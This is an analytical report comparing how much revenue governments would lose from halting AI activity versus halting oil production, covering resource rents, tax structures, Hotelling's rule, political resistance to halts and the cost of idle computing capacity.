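# Halting AI and halting oil: how the differences between resource rents and AI revenue change the cost to governments

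## How money from oil and from AI reaches a government

Oil and gas revenue funds much of public spending in some countries, and by the end of 2026 the AI boom was raising tax receipts in several American states. A government that halts either industry gives up part of that income. Writers who fear that governments will come to depend on AI revenue, and will then be unwilling to halt AI when they should, often use oil states as their model. How well the model fits depends on who earns the money, which tax applies and in which country, and whether the income can return after production stops.

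### Rent and the rentier state

Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource or asset in use. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish it from the normal return, the risk-adjusted profit needed to justify the investment in the first place. For oil, Krugman (2026), in *Is America Suffering from the “Resource Curse”?*, describes rent more simply as the value of the oil minus the cost of producing it. Governments want to tax rent because a tax on rent alone leaves the owner with a normal return, and so with no reason to stop producing. But rent is hard to identify. An oil company that drills a string of dry wells, or an AI developer that loses money for years, needs one very large success to break even. Korinek and Lockwood warn that the high profits from such a success may be compensation for risk rather than rent.

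A rentier state gets most of its revenue from resource rents rather than from taxes on its citizens' work and spending. The classic definition, in Beblawi's *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987), is stricter and has four conditions: rent predominates in the economy, it comes from abroad, only a few people generate it, and the government is its main recipient. In the Arab oil states Beblawi described, oil brought in more than 90% of budget revenue and employed 2 to 3% of the labour force. Iraq still fits this description, with oil providing 90% of the state's income according to Daoud's *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*.

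Beblawi required the rent to come from abroad because rent paid from within a country depends on a productive domestic economy. By his test, a country whose own businesses buy AI from its own developers would not be a rentier state, however much tax the developers paid. Drago and Laine's The Intelligence Curse (2025), an essay that did much to set out the comparison with AI, drops that condition. It counts Norway, which gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, as a rentier state, and predicts that taxes on AI companies will come to fund governments in the same way. The looser definition is more useful for estimating the cost of a halt, because a government loses the same revenue whether the customers were foreign or domestic.

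### From a barrel of oil to the budget

In most countries, the state owns the oil underground, regardless of who owns the land above it. The United States differs from nearly every other country in having widespread private ownership of minerals, according to *Ownership*, a federal government page from Natural Resources Revenue Data. The owner of the oil can charge for access to it, while the owner of an oil company receives the company's profits and bears its losses. A state can be one without the other. It can own all the oil in its territory, have no oil company, and rely on payments from foreign firms, or it can hold shares in a company that extracts oil the state doesn't own.

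*Cash Flow Analysis of Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Benninger, Devlin and colleagues, 2024), describes the usual ways governments collect money from oil. A royalty is a charge on production, normally a percentage of the oil's value, and the company owes it from the first day of production even if it makes no profit. Corporate income tax applies to what remains after costs. Some countries add a resource rent tax, which applies only after investors have earned a minimum return. Others use production sharing, in which the company first recovers its costs out of the oil and then splits the rest with the state. Many governments also hold a stake in the project, often through a national oil company.

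Suppose a barrel sells for $80 and costs $30 to find, produce and ship. A 10% royalty brings the state $8. Corporate tax at 30% on the remaining $42 of profit brings $12.60. If a national oil company owns a fifth of the field and pays tax like the other owners, it keeps a fifth of the $29.40 left after tax, or $5.88. The state ends up with $26.48 of the $50 profit.

That share, the part of a project's profit that reaches the state through taxes, royalties and ownership, is called the government take. It is 53% here, but it changes with the oil price. At $40 a barrel, the same rules give the state $6.64 of a $10 profit, or 66%, because the royalty is charged without deducting costs.

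Real projects run for decades, so Benninger and colleagues measure the take in present value, which is what a future payment is worth today after discounting at an interest rate. For a payment due in *t* years at an interest rate *r*:

present value = payment ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

At a 5% discount rate, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 now. The government take is the present value of everything the government receives from the project, divided by the present value of the project's pre-tax cash flow. The formula leaves out employees' income tax. This matters little for oil, which employs few people, but applying the formula to AI would miss a good part of the government's revenue.

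Norway's government receives petroleum money both as a tax collector and as an owner. Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues*, an official account, put the state's expected net cash flow from petroleum in 2025 at NOK 656 billion. Taxes on company profits accounted for 373 billion, and environmental taxes and area fees for 9 billion. The state's direct stakes in fields and pipelines, where it pays a share of the costs and receives the same share of the income, provided 239 billion. Dividends from Equinor, the oil company in which the state owns 67%, added 35 billion. Ownership therefore provided about two-fifths of the total. The Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) estimates a slightly higher total of NOK 686 billion for 2026.

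### From a dollar of AI spending to the budget

AI has no natural counterpart to the oil royalty, because it isn't extracted from the ground. AI revenue, meaning public income that exists because somebody builds or runs AI, comes mostly from ordinary taxes on companies and people. These taxes arise at different stages of a supply chain that often crosses borders. The host country is where AI is run or used, and the home country is where its owner is based and may book its profits.

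When a customer buys an AI service, the sale can carry sales tax or value-added tax, although business buyers can usually reclaim the latter. The model developer spends part of the remaining revenue on staff. Their pay is subject to income tax and payroll tax (the levy on wages that funds pensions and health care), and their shares are taxed when they receive or sell them. The developer owes corporate income tax if it makes a profit. If it spends more than it earns, it may owe little or none, but its employees and investors can already be paying a lot of tax. *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* (Marsden, 2026) attributes California's higher revenue projections to technology share prices, capital gains and the pay of high-earning employees.

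Much of the developer's spending on computing goes to data centre operators, who can owe local taxes such as property tax on land and buildings, sales tax on servers and, in a few places, a tax on electricity. Virginia has charged data centres $0.011 per kilowatt-hour since July 2026. At that rate, a site drawing one gigawatt around the clock would owe about $96 million a year. But only the first $600 million the state collects each year can go to its general fund, and the rest goes towards refunds to operators. Consumption beyond an average of roughly 6.2 gigawatts therefore adds nothing to the general budget. Governments elsewhere have waived taxes to attract the industry. Marsden cites an estimate that Wisconsin could forgo $1.5 billion in sales tax on data centres between 2024 and 2028. A state that has already waived a tax would lose less revenue from a halt.

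The operator in turn buys chips, and the chip maker's profit is taxable mainly where the chip maker books it. A country with large chip makers, such as South Korea, can therefore collect AI revenue from machines running on another continent, and can lose it because of another government's decision.

The last link in the chain is the firms that use AI, whose use of it can raise or lower government revenue. If AI makes a firm more profitable, the firm pays more corporate tax. If it does so by replacing workers, revenue from other taxes falls, because payroll taxes apply only to human labour (Faivre and Cen, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) puts the tax on a worker at about a third of the cost of employing one. When an AI agent does the same job, the value of the work becomes profit or capital gain, which governments tax far less and which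 may arise abroad.

*The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), by the US legislature's forecaster, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), projects federal revenue of $5,596 billion in 2026. Individual income and payroll taxes account for 82% of that, and corporate income taxes across all industries account for 7%. If revenue from the two larger taxes fell by 1%, corporate tax revenue would have to rise by 11% to make up the difference.

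Growth may still outweigh the erosion. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) project that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by as much as $216 billion, or 3.3%, by 2030. The increase would be smaller if the gains went to owners of capital instead of workers. Such revenue comes from the whole economy, and government accounts don't list it separately as AI revenue.

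### Four degrees of withdrawal

Withdrawal is a government decision to stop some AI activity. It can range from pausing research to switching off systems that people use every day, and the taxes at stake depend on which activity stops.

| Degree of withdrawal | What stops | Taxes that fall first | Taxes that mostly continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing new training | Training of new models; existing models stay in service | Tax on share gains, chip makers' profit tax, sales tax on new equipment | Taxes on AI services, property tax, much of the electricity tax |
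| Stopping one deployed model | One model's service to its customers | That developer's profit tax | Nearly all others, if customers switch to another model |
| Limiting computing capacity | New data centres and chips, or some of those already running | Sales tax on equipment, electricity tax, chip makers' profit tax, taxes on construction wages | Taxes on the services that remaining capacity can supply |
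| Shutting AI services down broadly | Training and use of most models | All of the above, and profit taxes on firms that rely on AI | Property tax until assessors mark the buildings down; taxes on wages where firms hire people back |

How much a treasury loses from a halt depends on which AI activities stop and which taxes it relies on, not just on how many activities stop. A country that exports chips could lose more from a pause in training, which cuts orders for new machines, than from the closure of a popular chatbot. Training is an expense, so a pause may raise a developer's taxable profit for a while, but it may also lower the share price because investors expect less growth. A treasury that relies on taxing capital gains would then lose revenue at once, while one that relies on corporate tax might briefly gain.

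When oil exporters cut output together, the price rises and offsets part of their loss. If limits on capacity made computing scarce, the owners of existing data centres could likewise charge more, so their profits, and the tax on those profits, would fall by less than capacity did. Revenue from an electricity tax charged per kilowatt-hour would still fall in proportion to electricity use.

### Where oil and AI may part

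The plainest difference is that oil can be stored. Oil that a company does not pump this year is still there next year, and whether the owner loses by waiting depends on how the price moves against the rate of interest, a relation that economists call Hotelling's rule. An idle hour in a data centre cannot be recovered. A developer can store a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, at little cost, but the model may be out of date when it returns to service. Drago and Laine observe that AI cannot run out as oil can. That affects how long the income could last, but sales missed during a year's halt are still lost.

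Who bears the loss from a halt depends on who owns the industry. A state that owns the oil in the ground and much of the industry that extracts it bears most of the lost profit itself. When private or foreign shareholders own the AI companies, they bear most of the loss, and the government loses the tax it would have collected on the profits.

Benninger and colleagues describe oil and mining projects as tied to their location, whereas an AI developer can serve customers from another country. Faivre and Cen expect that even a tax on electricity or water could send some computing abroad. A country that halts AI on its own may therefore lose the revenue while the activity continues elsewhere.

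A halt's effect on other taxes is the hardest to predict. The Gulf states collect little from other taxes, which Daoud puts at less than 5% of GDP, against about 25% in advanced economies. The countries where most AI money now arises tax wages heavily, so a halt could restore some wage taxes where AI had displaced workers, or reduce all tax receipts where it had made workers more productive. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider the outcome highly uncertain, so they work through several combinations of faster growth, lost jobs and a larger share of income for capital.

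All four differences can affect both the cash a government receives this year and the present value of everything it will ever receive. Suppose an oil field pays the state $100 million a year, and the government postpones one year's production by five years and then sells the oil at the same profit. This year's budget is short by $100 million. At 4% interest the postponed payment is worth $82 million today, so the lasting loss is $18 million, and a government with good credit can borrow to cover the shortfall until the payment arrives. Suppose instead that a data centre that pays $100 million a year in tax stands idle for a year. This year's budget is again short by $100 million, but no later payment replaces the lost tax, so the loss in present value is the full $100 million.

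A government can also give up a great deal of money without any gap in this year's cash, for example by refusing permission for an oil field or a data centre that was due to start paying in 2032.

Savings help a government withstand a loss of oil income. Norway pays its petroleum income into a fund that held around NOK 19.8 trillion at the end of 2024, and the budget draws on the fund, so public services could run through a year without oil money. Iraq, where the government employs about 40% of the workforce and oil supplies nearly all its income, would soon struggle to pay salaries. Norway would lose much more from a permanent halt than from a temporary one. Offshore Engineer's *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b* puts the 2025 cash from the state's direct stakes in fields and pipelines at NOK 243 billion, and the total value of those stakes at NOK 1.41 trillion. Closing the fields for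 a year would put at most that year's cash at risk, and much of the oil could still be sold later. Closing them for good would cost the state the total value, nearly six times as much.

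## Three views on whether AI is harder to halt than oil

Norway could pay for a year without oil, but a government that can afford a halt may still refuse to order one. A halt can be hard because it leaves the government short of money, or because the people who lose money fight back. The two problems don't always occur together, because a halt that costs the treasury little can still ruin shareholders.

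One view is that the politics of halting AI and halting oil are the same, because a government protects whatever pays it. A second is that AI is harder to halt, because of how it earns money and how easily it moves. A third is that AI is easier to halt, because governments have less of their own money in it. Only the first view has an existing literature, which is mainly about how governments treat their citizens. Nobody appears to have argued at length for the other two, and the case for each is inferred from work on related questions, such as how investors respond to regulation and how multinational companies avoid tax.

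### The politics are the same

The argument has three premises:

1. Governments look after whatever provides their revenue.
2. As AI takes over people's work, AI profits will provide more of that revenue and wages will provide less.
3. A government that lives on one source of income will resist halting it, whether the source is an oil field or a data centre.

Drago and Laine defend the first two views. They argue that governments and large companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages gains when its citizens become more productive, so it has a reason to pay for schools, roads and courts. A government funded by oil needs only enough of these to get the oil to port. Drago and Laine call the AI version of this problem the intelligence curse. Once AI can do people's jobs more cheaply,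 governments and companies lose their incentive to invest in people.

They also suggest that the curse is taking hold when the budgets of rich countries start to resemble those of resource states, with AI companies in the place of oil. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's government revenue.

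Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. An oil state still needs some people to run the industry, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. A government living on AI that keeps improving would not need workers to run the industry or have that reason to diversify, so it would have little to fall back on during a halt.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper about how people could lose influence over society without a sudden takeover by AI. They reason that if AI eventually performs much of a country's labour and innovation, it will also generate much of its output, and therefore much of its tax revenue. The state would then depend less on its citizens' skills and more on AI systems and their profits. This would weaken one of the main drivers of democracy, as has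 happened in rentier states. They don't estimate how large AI's share of revenue would have to be for this to happen.

Their account of rentier states suggests how dependence might turn into resistance to a halt. Oil money lets a government buy the loyalty of powerful groups such as the army, and a halt would interrupt those payments. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if citizens who have lost their work live on AI wealth handed out by the state, the state would gain economic leverage over them. Those citizens would also have a reason to oppose a halt, since it would put their income at risk. Public employees in Iraq are already in that position with oil.

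Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, likewise expect governments to earn most of their revenue from taxing AI capital and to lose interest in their citizens. They propose a token tax, a charge at the point of sale on tokens, the small units of text by which developers bill for AI use. At a rate of 10%, a developer would pay the government ten cents for every dollar of tokens it sold to final consumers. Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt such a tax early, while they still have a reason to care about citizens.

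The tax could make a halt harder, though. Like an oil royalty, it would bring in money even from a developer that made no profit, and the government would lose that money as soon as sales stopped.

Irwin and colleagues overstate the harm oil does to citizens when they write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whose evidence on Oman suggests otherwise. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource rents between 1995 and 2014, at slightly over $8,000 per person, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Countries with similar oil income can therefore treat their citizens very differently.

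Norway is a bigger problem for the argument. If the source of a government's revenue alone determined how it treated its people, Norway should have neglected its own. Drago and Laine themselves count it as a rentier state, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person. Yet it ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, a measure of health, education and income.

Drago and Laine reply that Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest and capable civil service when it found oil. They cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. They doubt that many governments could follow Norway's example. This reply leaves much of the objection unanswered, because several of the countries with large AI industries are also established democracies.

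Kulveit and colleagues offer a better reply. They expect AI to take over work in administration, policing and the courts, so that a government would need less cooperation from the people who now hold it to account. Because AI could replace civil servants, which oil never did in Norway, it could weaken the institutions that protected Norway from the resource curse.

Norway does, however, fit the argument about halting fairly well. Its institutions have led it to save much of its oil money and spend the rest carefully, but not to stop producing oil. A government can treat its citizens well and still protect its oil industry, and it may protect the industry partly because oil pays for that treatment. So the claim that governments resist halting industries that fund them could be true even if the intelligence curse never happens. A government that depended heavily on oil and stopped producing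 it anyway would be evidence against the claim.

If this view is right, a government that gets 30% of its revenue from oil and one that gets 30% from AI should find a halt about equally hard.

### AI is harder to halt

A government that orders a company to stop doing something can't also order investors to put their money into something else. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom built an argument on this in "The Market as Prison" (1982). *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises it. In a market economy, companies invest and hire only when they have an inducement. When a reform weakens the inducement, they cut back, and unemployment or slow growth follows automatically. Farrelly gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. No party would do it, even though some voters might like the idea, because the job losses and the flight of capital would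 outweigh the gains. Lindblom thought markets hold back change in this way without stopping it altogether.

Companies can also deliberately withhold investment while demanding changes in policy. Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018) call this a "capital strike" and describe cases from the Obama presidency. They write that large banks and corporations affect tax collection, among other things, through their control of capital. A government that halts AI could therefore lose revenue from other industries too, if investors there come to expect similar treatment.

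Private oil companies also need inducements to invest, so Lindblom's argument explains why any halt is hard without showing that AI is harder to halt than oil. To show that, the argument needs four more premises:

1. Idle computing capacity earns nothing later, while oil left in the ground can still be sold.
2. AI companies can move much of their work to another country, while an oil company can't move its field.
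3. Foreign competitors will take the customers of a halted AI company and may keep them.
4. AI depends on private investors, who will start to cut back as soon as they expect a halt, while a state that owns its oil company can tell it to wait.

The loss from idle capacity is greatest for services that customers need immediately. If a halt prevents a bank from checking today's payments for fraud, the bank won't buy twice as many checks next year. A developer that postpones training a new model can still train it later, though perhaps after its competitors have released theirs.

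A company's ability to leave a country matters less when most of its customers are there. The political science site Good Authority describes research by Culpepper and Reinke on the bank rescues that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The US Treasury Secretary, Hank Paulson, wanted every major bank, including the healthy ones, to accept state capital so that the government wouldn't own stakes in only the worst. When the head of Wells Fargo objected, Paulson warned that regulators would declare the bank short of capital. Wells Fargo took the money because American banks depended heavily on the American market. In Britain, HSBC refused to take part and threatened to sue. It had large deposits in other countries and less to fear from British regulators.

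Like HSBC, an AI developer that sells all over the world can serve its customers from somewhere else if a small country orders it to shut a data centre. A developer that makes most of its sales in the country ordering the halt is closer to Wells Fargo, because moving its servers abroad won't bring its customers back if that country bans the sale of AI services. Irwin and colleagues rely on the same fact when they propose taxing tokens where the customer is rather than where the model runs. But they accept that high taxes can influence where innovative companies settle, and a ban would presumably influence them more.

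Competitors threaten oil exporters too. But a refinery that switches to another country's oil can usually switch back, whereas a customer that switches to another AI supplier may have to rebuild its software and retrain its staff. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares today's AI companies with the foreign oil companies that operated in the Middle East in the 20th century. It describes how the chip maker NVIDIA can tie customers to its own way of building AI through software licences priced by the number of chips. NVIDIA has also trained more than 100,000 developers in India. Such ties would make customers hard to win back after a long halt, but they might help the halted company in a short one, because customers who find it expensive to leave may wait.

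A country that halts AI can also lose more than sales. Kulveit and colleagues expect growing pressure on governments to adopt AI so that they don't fall behind other countries in defence and economic strength. An oil exporter that closes its fields can import oil to keep its factories and army running. A country that stops running AI can likewise import AI services if it still allows people to use them. If it bans their use, for which the closest equivalent in oil would be a ban on petrol, it loses the benefits of AI as well as the revenue.

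Smaller countries also worry about how the American and Chinese governments would respond. Irwin and colleagues point out that these two countries contain most of the AI supply chain and can put pressure on others that try to regulate AI. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. A halt could cost American companies far more than those taxes did. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together would be harder to pressure, and note that the European Union passed its AI Act despite American opposition.

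Companies do not always get their way. *How does business power operate* describes a Dutch dispute over whether to abolish the tax on dividends, which big business unexpectedly lost in 2018. The power that companies draw from their investment decisions can also change during a war, an epidemic or a depression, when governments have other priorities. A government might well halt AI in response to a serious accident or an immediate danger, and investors' objections could matter less then than in an ordinary tax dispute.

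According to the same article, this power depends on what officials believe companies will do. Ministers who expect AI companies to leave may never order a halt, even if most of the companies would have stayed.

### AI is easier to halt

Here the argument starts from how little of AI's income belongs to governments:

1. Treasuries collect only a small part of the income that AI generates.
2. Private shareholders, many of them foreign, bear most of the loss from a halt.
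3. When AI stops doing paid work, employers need people again, and governments tax wages more heavily than profits.

Suppose an oil field and an AI company each make a profit of $100 million a year. The state takes $75 million of the oil profit through taxes and ownership, and $15 million of the AI profit through taxes. Halting oil for a year would then cost the treasury $75 million, and halting AI would cost it $15 million. If employers rehire workers the AI had replaced, and those workers pay $10 million in tax, the net cost of halting AI falls to $5 million. Closing the oil field brings no such benefit, because the oil hadn't replaced any workers. These invented figures show how AI could be as profitable as oil and still be much cheaper for a government to give up.

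Irwin and colleagues provide some support for the claim that treasuries collect little. AI companies can transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, which reduces tax revenue in the countries where their customers live. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so most other governments have no such company to tax. Irwin and colleagues regard this as an injustice that a token tax would help to correct. But it is an advantage for a government considering a halt, because a treasury that collects nothing from an AI company's profits has none of that revenue to lose. This advantage shrinks as governments become more successful at taxing AI.

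Irwin and colleagues also cite research finding that government revenue falls as automation increases. If that is right, a halt might increase some revenues. But employers can rehire only people who still have the skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills once a job looks likely to be automated, even before AI can do it. If a halt came after one year of heavy AI use, people might return to their old jobs. After ten years, many would have retired, and few younger people would have trained to replace them.

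The shareholders' loss also costs the government some tax on share gains. The bigger difficulty is that shareholders have a reason to prevent the loss. In the example, the AI company's owners lose $85 million, while private owners lose at most $25 million from the closure of the oil field, and nothing if the state owns all of it. The AI company's owners can spend some of the $85 million on lobbying and lawsuits, or move their next investment abroad. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation to protect future profits, and expect such incentives to grow.

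Private ownership therefore makes a halt cheaper for the treasury but creates more determined opponents. Under state ownership, a minister can tell a national oil company to stop without facing opposition from shareholders, but the finance ministry then has to replace the lost revenue.

The dispute with Drago and Laine is partly about timing. They describe a future in which AI companies fund the state, whereas the claim that treasuries collect little from AI applies to governments that still rely mainly on taxing people. Both could be right, in which case a halt would cost governments fairly little at first and more as their AI revenue grew.

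### Where the analogy with oil breaks down

All three views compare AI with oil, and Yew and colleagues discuss how far that comparison can go. Companies now sell governments "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country produces with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Yew and colleagues ask how much control the buyers get. To answer this, they examine the concessions under which foreign companies once extracted oil in the Middle East. The Iraq Petroleum Company, for example, was foreign-owned despite its name.

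Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy between oil and AI is imperfect. Oil companies made contracts with governments for access to a resource already in the country, while AI companies present themselves as bringing and developing the resource. Oil also has to come from where it lies, whereas AI companies describe AI as something any country can grow, even though it needs physical things such as data centres. They caution that a company that appears to be providing a resource may also be extracting one, such as data, and that describing the company as a provider can hide this.

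These limits concern the relationship between companies and countries, but they also affect tax revenue and halting. A government that expels a foreign oil company still has the oil, though producers that nationalised their industries continued to rely on foreign expertise because much of the engineering and research took place elsewhere. A government that falls out with a foreign AI company may keep the chips but lose access to the models that made them useful. Yew and colleagues point out that cloud companies can cut off their clients. A government might therefore need a company's consent to restart its AI after a halt, which would make it more reluctant to begin one.

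The same difference can also make a halt cheaper. Many countries that use AI buy it from foreign companies, whereas oil-producing countries earn money by selling oil abroad. If the government of an AI-buying country stops using AI, it saves the fees it was paying and gives up no royalties, though it may lose whatever productivity the AI had added.

### Four questions that divide the views

If the politics of halting oil and halting AI are the same, the differences between the two matter only to the extent that they change how much of a government's revenue is at stake. If AI is harder or easier to halt, the answers to four questions explain why.

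1. **Is the revenue postponed or lost?** Some of AI's customers might delay their purchases until the halt ended, and some of an oil producer's customers might never return.

2. **Who owns the source, and what share of its income does the treasury collect?** A government that collects a large share has more revenue to lose. One that collects a small share may face private owners with more to lose and more reason to resist.

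3. **Does the activity stop, or does it move to another country?** The answer may depend on whether the government bans running AI or selling it, how large its market is, and whether other countries halt at the same time.

4. **Which taxes remain after AI is withdrawn?** Employers might rehire people and restore some of the taxes on wages. They might also find that the skills have gone, or that their businesses earn less without AI and pay less tax.

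## Is revenue postponed or lost when production stops?

A government's loss from halting an oil field for a year depends on what the oil will sell for later and how soon the field can produce it. Economists' standard method for calculating this loss also works for AI, but gives rather different results.

### Hotelling's rule

In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling asked when the owner of a mine or an oil field should extract the resource. If a barrel of oil sells for $80 and costs $30 to extract, the owner gains $50, which economists call the net price.

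1. An owner who extracts the barrel now and invests the $50 at 5% has $52.50 in a year.
2. An owner who waits has whatever the net price is in a year.
3. If owners expect next year's net price to be below $52.50, they extract now. If they expect it to be higher, they wait.
4. When many owners rush to sell, today's price falls. Less oil is then left for next year, so next year's price rises. This goes on until selling and waiting pay equally well.

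In a competitive market, the net price should therefore rise at the rate of interest *r*:

net price after *t* years = net price today × (1 + *r*)^*t*

The market price rises more slowly, because only the net part has to grow. Here the market price rises from $80 to $82.50, or about 3%. As Sinn (2008) states the rule in *Public policies against global warming*, the yearly rise in the price divided by the net price equals the interest rate.

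If the rule held exactly, a temporary halt would cost an oil-owning state nothing in present value, because the same barrels would later sell for enough to make up for the wait.

*Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* (2022) notes that many resource prices have not risen as Hotelling's simple model predicts. Tests based on past prices tend to reject this prediction, while tests based on expectations generally don't. The paper attributes the difference to continued discoveries. Each large discovery makes the resource less scarce and lowers the prices that owners can expect. Investors may therefore be right to expect rising prices even if prices then fail to rise. A finance ministry shouldn't count on higher prices later to make up for the delay in revenue.

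### A one-year halt, worked through

Suppose an oil field brings the state $100 million a year and has *N* years of output left. The government closes it for a year, and all its remaining output then comes exactly one year later than it would have.

In most years the closure makes no difference. Next year the state sells the same amount of oil at the same price as it would have without the halt, and so on until the field's last year. The state gives up this year's revenue and gets one extra year of revenue at the end. If the net price grows at a rate *g*, the share of this year's revenue that the state loses for good is:

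share lost = 1 − *w*^*N*, where *w* = (1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *r*)

At an interest rate of 5%, the shares are as follows.

| Years of output left | Net price stays flat | Net price rises 2% a year | Net price rises 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 13% | 0% |
| 20 | 62% | 44% | 0% |
| 100 | 99% | 94% | 0% |

If prices stay flat, a state whose field has 20 years left loses $62 million of the $100 million. A state with 100 years of oil left has to wait that long for the extra payment, which is worth less than $1 million today. A government can therefore lose most of the revenue's value even though it keeps the oil. The usual reassurance that oil left in the ground isn't lost is most misleading for countries with the longest-lasting reserves, even though they might seem best placed to wait.

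The loss looks smaller as a share of the whole field's value. Postponing every payment by a year multiplies that value by *w*, so if prices are flat, the owner loses 4.8% of it whether the field has five years left or a hundred. The owner of a longer-lived field loses more dollars because the field is worth more.

The loss also rises with the interest rate. A government that borrows at 10% would lose 38% of the year's revenue from a five-year field and 85% from a 20-year one. The same halt therefore costs a government with poor credit more than it costs Norway.

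All these figures assume that the field never makes up the missed output. If it could produce twice as much the following year, the state would get its money one year late and, at flat prices, lose only 4.8% of the year's revenue.

### How fast halted oil can come back

Existing wells probably can't do that. *Hotelling under Pressure* (Anderson, Kellogg and Salant, 2018) found that output from existing wells in Texas did not respond to oil prices, while drilling responded strongly. *Oil Prices and Production* (NBER, 2014), a summary of an earlier version of that paper by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that pressure in the underground reservoir limits how fast a well can produce. Pressure is high in a new well and falls as the oil comes out.

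Oil producers kept their wells running in 1998 and 1999, although by Hotelling's reasoning they should have closed them and waited. Oil was very cheap, and traders expected its price to rise faster than the interest rate. But an owner who held oil back could not have sold all of it when the price peaked, because the well would have released it gradually over the rest of its life.

A closed well should therefore restart at roughly the rate at which it stopped, provided that the closure doesn't damage it. Its whole output moves back a year, as in the worked example. But the example assumed level output, and a real well produces most of its oil early. If a well's output falls by 15% a year, with flat prices and 5% interest, a year's closure still costs 4.8% of the well's value. But that value is only 5.25 times the current year's revenue, so the state loses the equivalent of 25% of that year's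 revenue, much less than it would from a long-lived field with steady output.

New wells are easier to postpone. If a government forbids drilling for a year, companies keep the money they would have spent and can drill faster once the ban ends. They may have to pay more to do so, because drilling rigs become more expensive to hire when many companies want them at once. The state would then collect less tax on the profit from each well.

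### Owners who see a halt coming

Owners can also act before a halt begins. Sinn argued that climate policies can lead owners to extract oil faster if they expect the policies to tighten, an effect known as the green paradox. Suppose a government takes 50% of the net price this year and has announced that it will take 60% next year. The owner of a barrel with a net price of $50 keeps $25 by selling now. Waiting until next year, when the net price is $52.50, would leave only $21, so the owner sells now. A tax that stayed at 50% would give the owner no reason to sell early.

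Fear of losing the field has a similar effect. Sinn adds the yearly risk of expropriation to the interest rate. At 5% interest, an owner who sees a 5% chance each year of losing the field needs the net price to rise by about 10% a year for waiting to be worthwhile. An owner who expects a permanent ban has much the same incentive to produce early. High extraction costs weaken this incentive because they reduce what the owner gains by producing sooner.

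Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, looked for the effect in oil prices. In 2009 and 2010, people could bet on whether the US Congress would pass the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which would have limited emissions far into the future. On days when the bill's chances rose, the price of oil for later delivery fell, with the largest drops for the most distant dates. The amount of oil in storage also fell. Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2%.

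Oil companies may respond to climate policy by investing less rather than rushing to extract. Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, estimate that climate policies reduced investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019. The companies cut back in advance because they expected demand to fall.

The disagreement matters less for a finance ministry than for the climate. Owners with oil in storage have good reason to sell it before a ban, while those who haven't drilled yet have good reason never to start, since a new well needs years of sales to repay its cost. Announcing a halt could therefore bring a government some revenue early, at lower prices, and cost it revenue from fields that nobody develops.

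An AI company is less able than an oil producer to bring production forward before a halt. A developer that expects a pause in training can train as much as possible beforehand, but a data centre already running at full capacity can't take on extra computing.

### What an idle hour costs

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) divides the hourly cost of an AI chip into three parts:

- depreciation, which is the purchase price spread over the hours the chip is expected to work
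- electricity, including the power for cooling and other equipment
- maintenance, at about 3% of the purchase price a year

An idle chip saves the electricity and perhaps some of the maintenance. Depreciation continues, because the owner has already paid for the chip.

Electricity costs little compared with what a chip earns. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news report (정, 2026). *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) puts the average draw of a machine with eight such chips at 7.3 kilowatts, or about 0.9 per chip. If cooling and other equipment add 30% and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hour's power costs about 18 cents. Maintenance on a $40,000 chip would add 14 cents. Leaving the chip idle for an hour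 therefore saves at most 32 cents and gives up $3.28, a net loss of at least 90% of the income.

For a site with 100,000 of these chips, rented out around the clock, that comes to at least $2.6 billion a year. If the owner pays tax on its profits, the government loses that amount times its tax rate. Some of the government's loss may come in later years, because many countries let a company deduct this year's loss from future profits.

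Delay can also cost a company enough to change which power supply is cheapest overall. Newkirk and colleagues compared several ways of powering a new AI data centre in the United States. Solar panels and batteries on a direct-current network were rarely the cheapest source of energy, but they were quick to build. When the researchers included the value of computing lost during construction, this option had the lowest cost in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas plants could be built faster than they are now.

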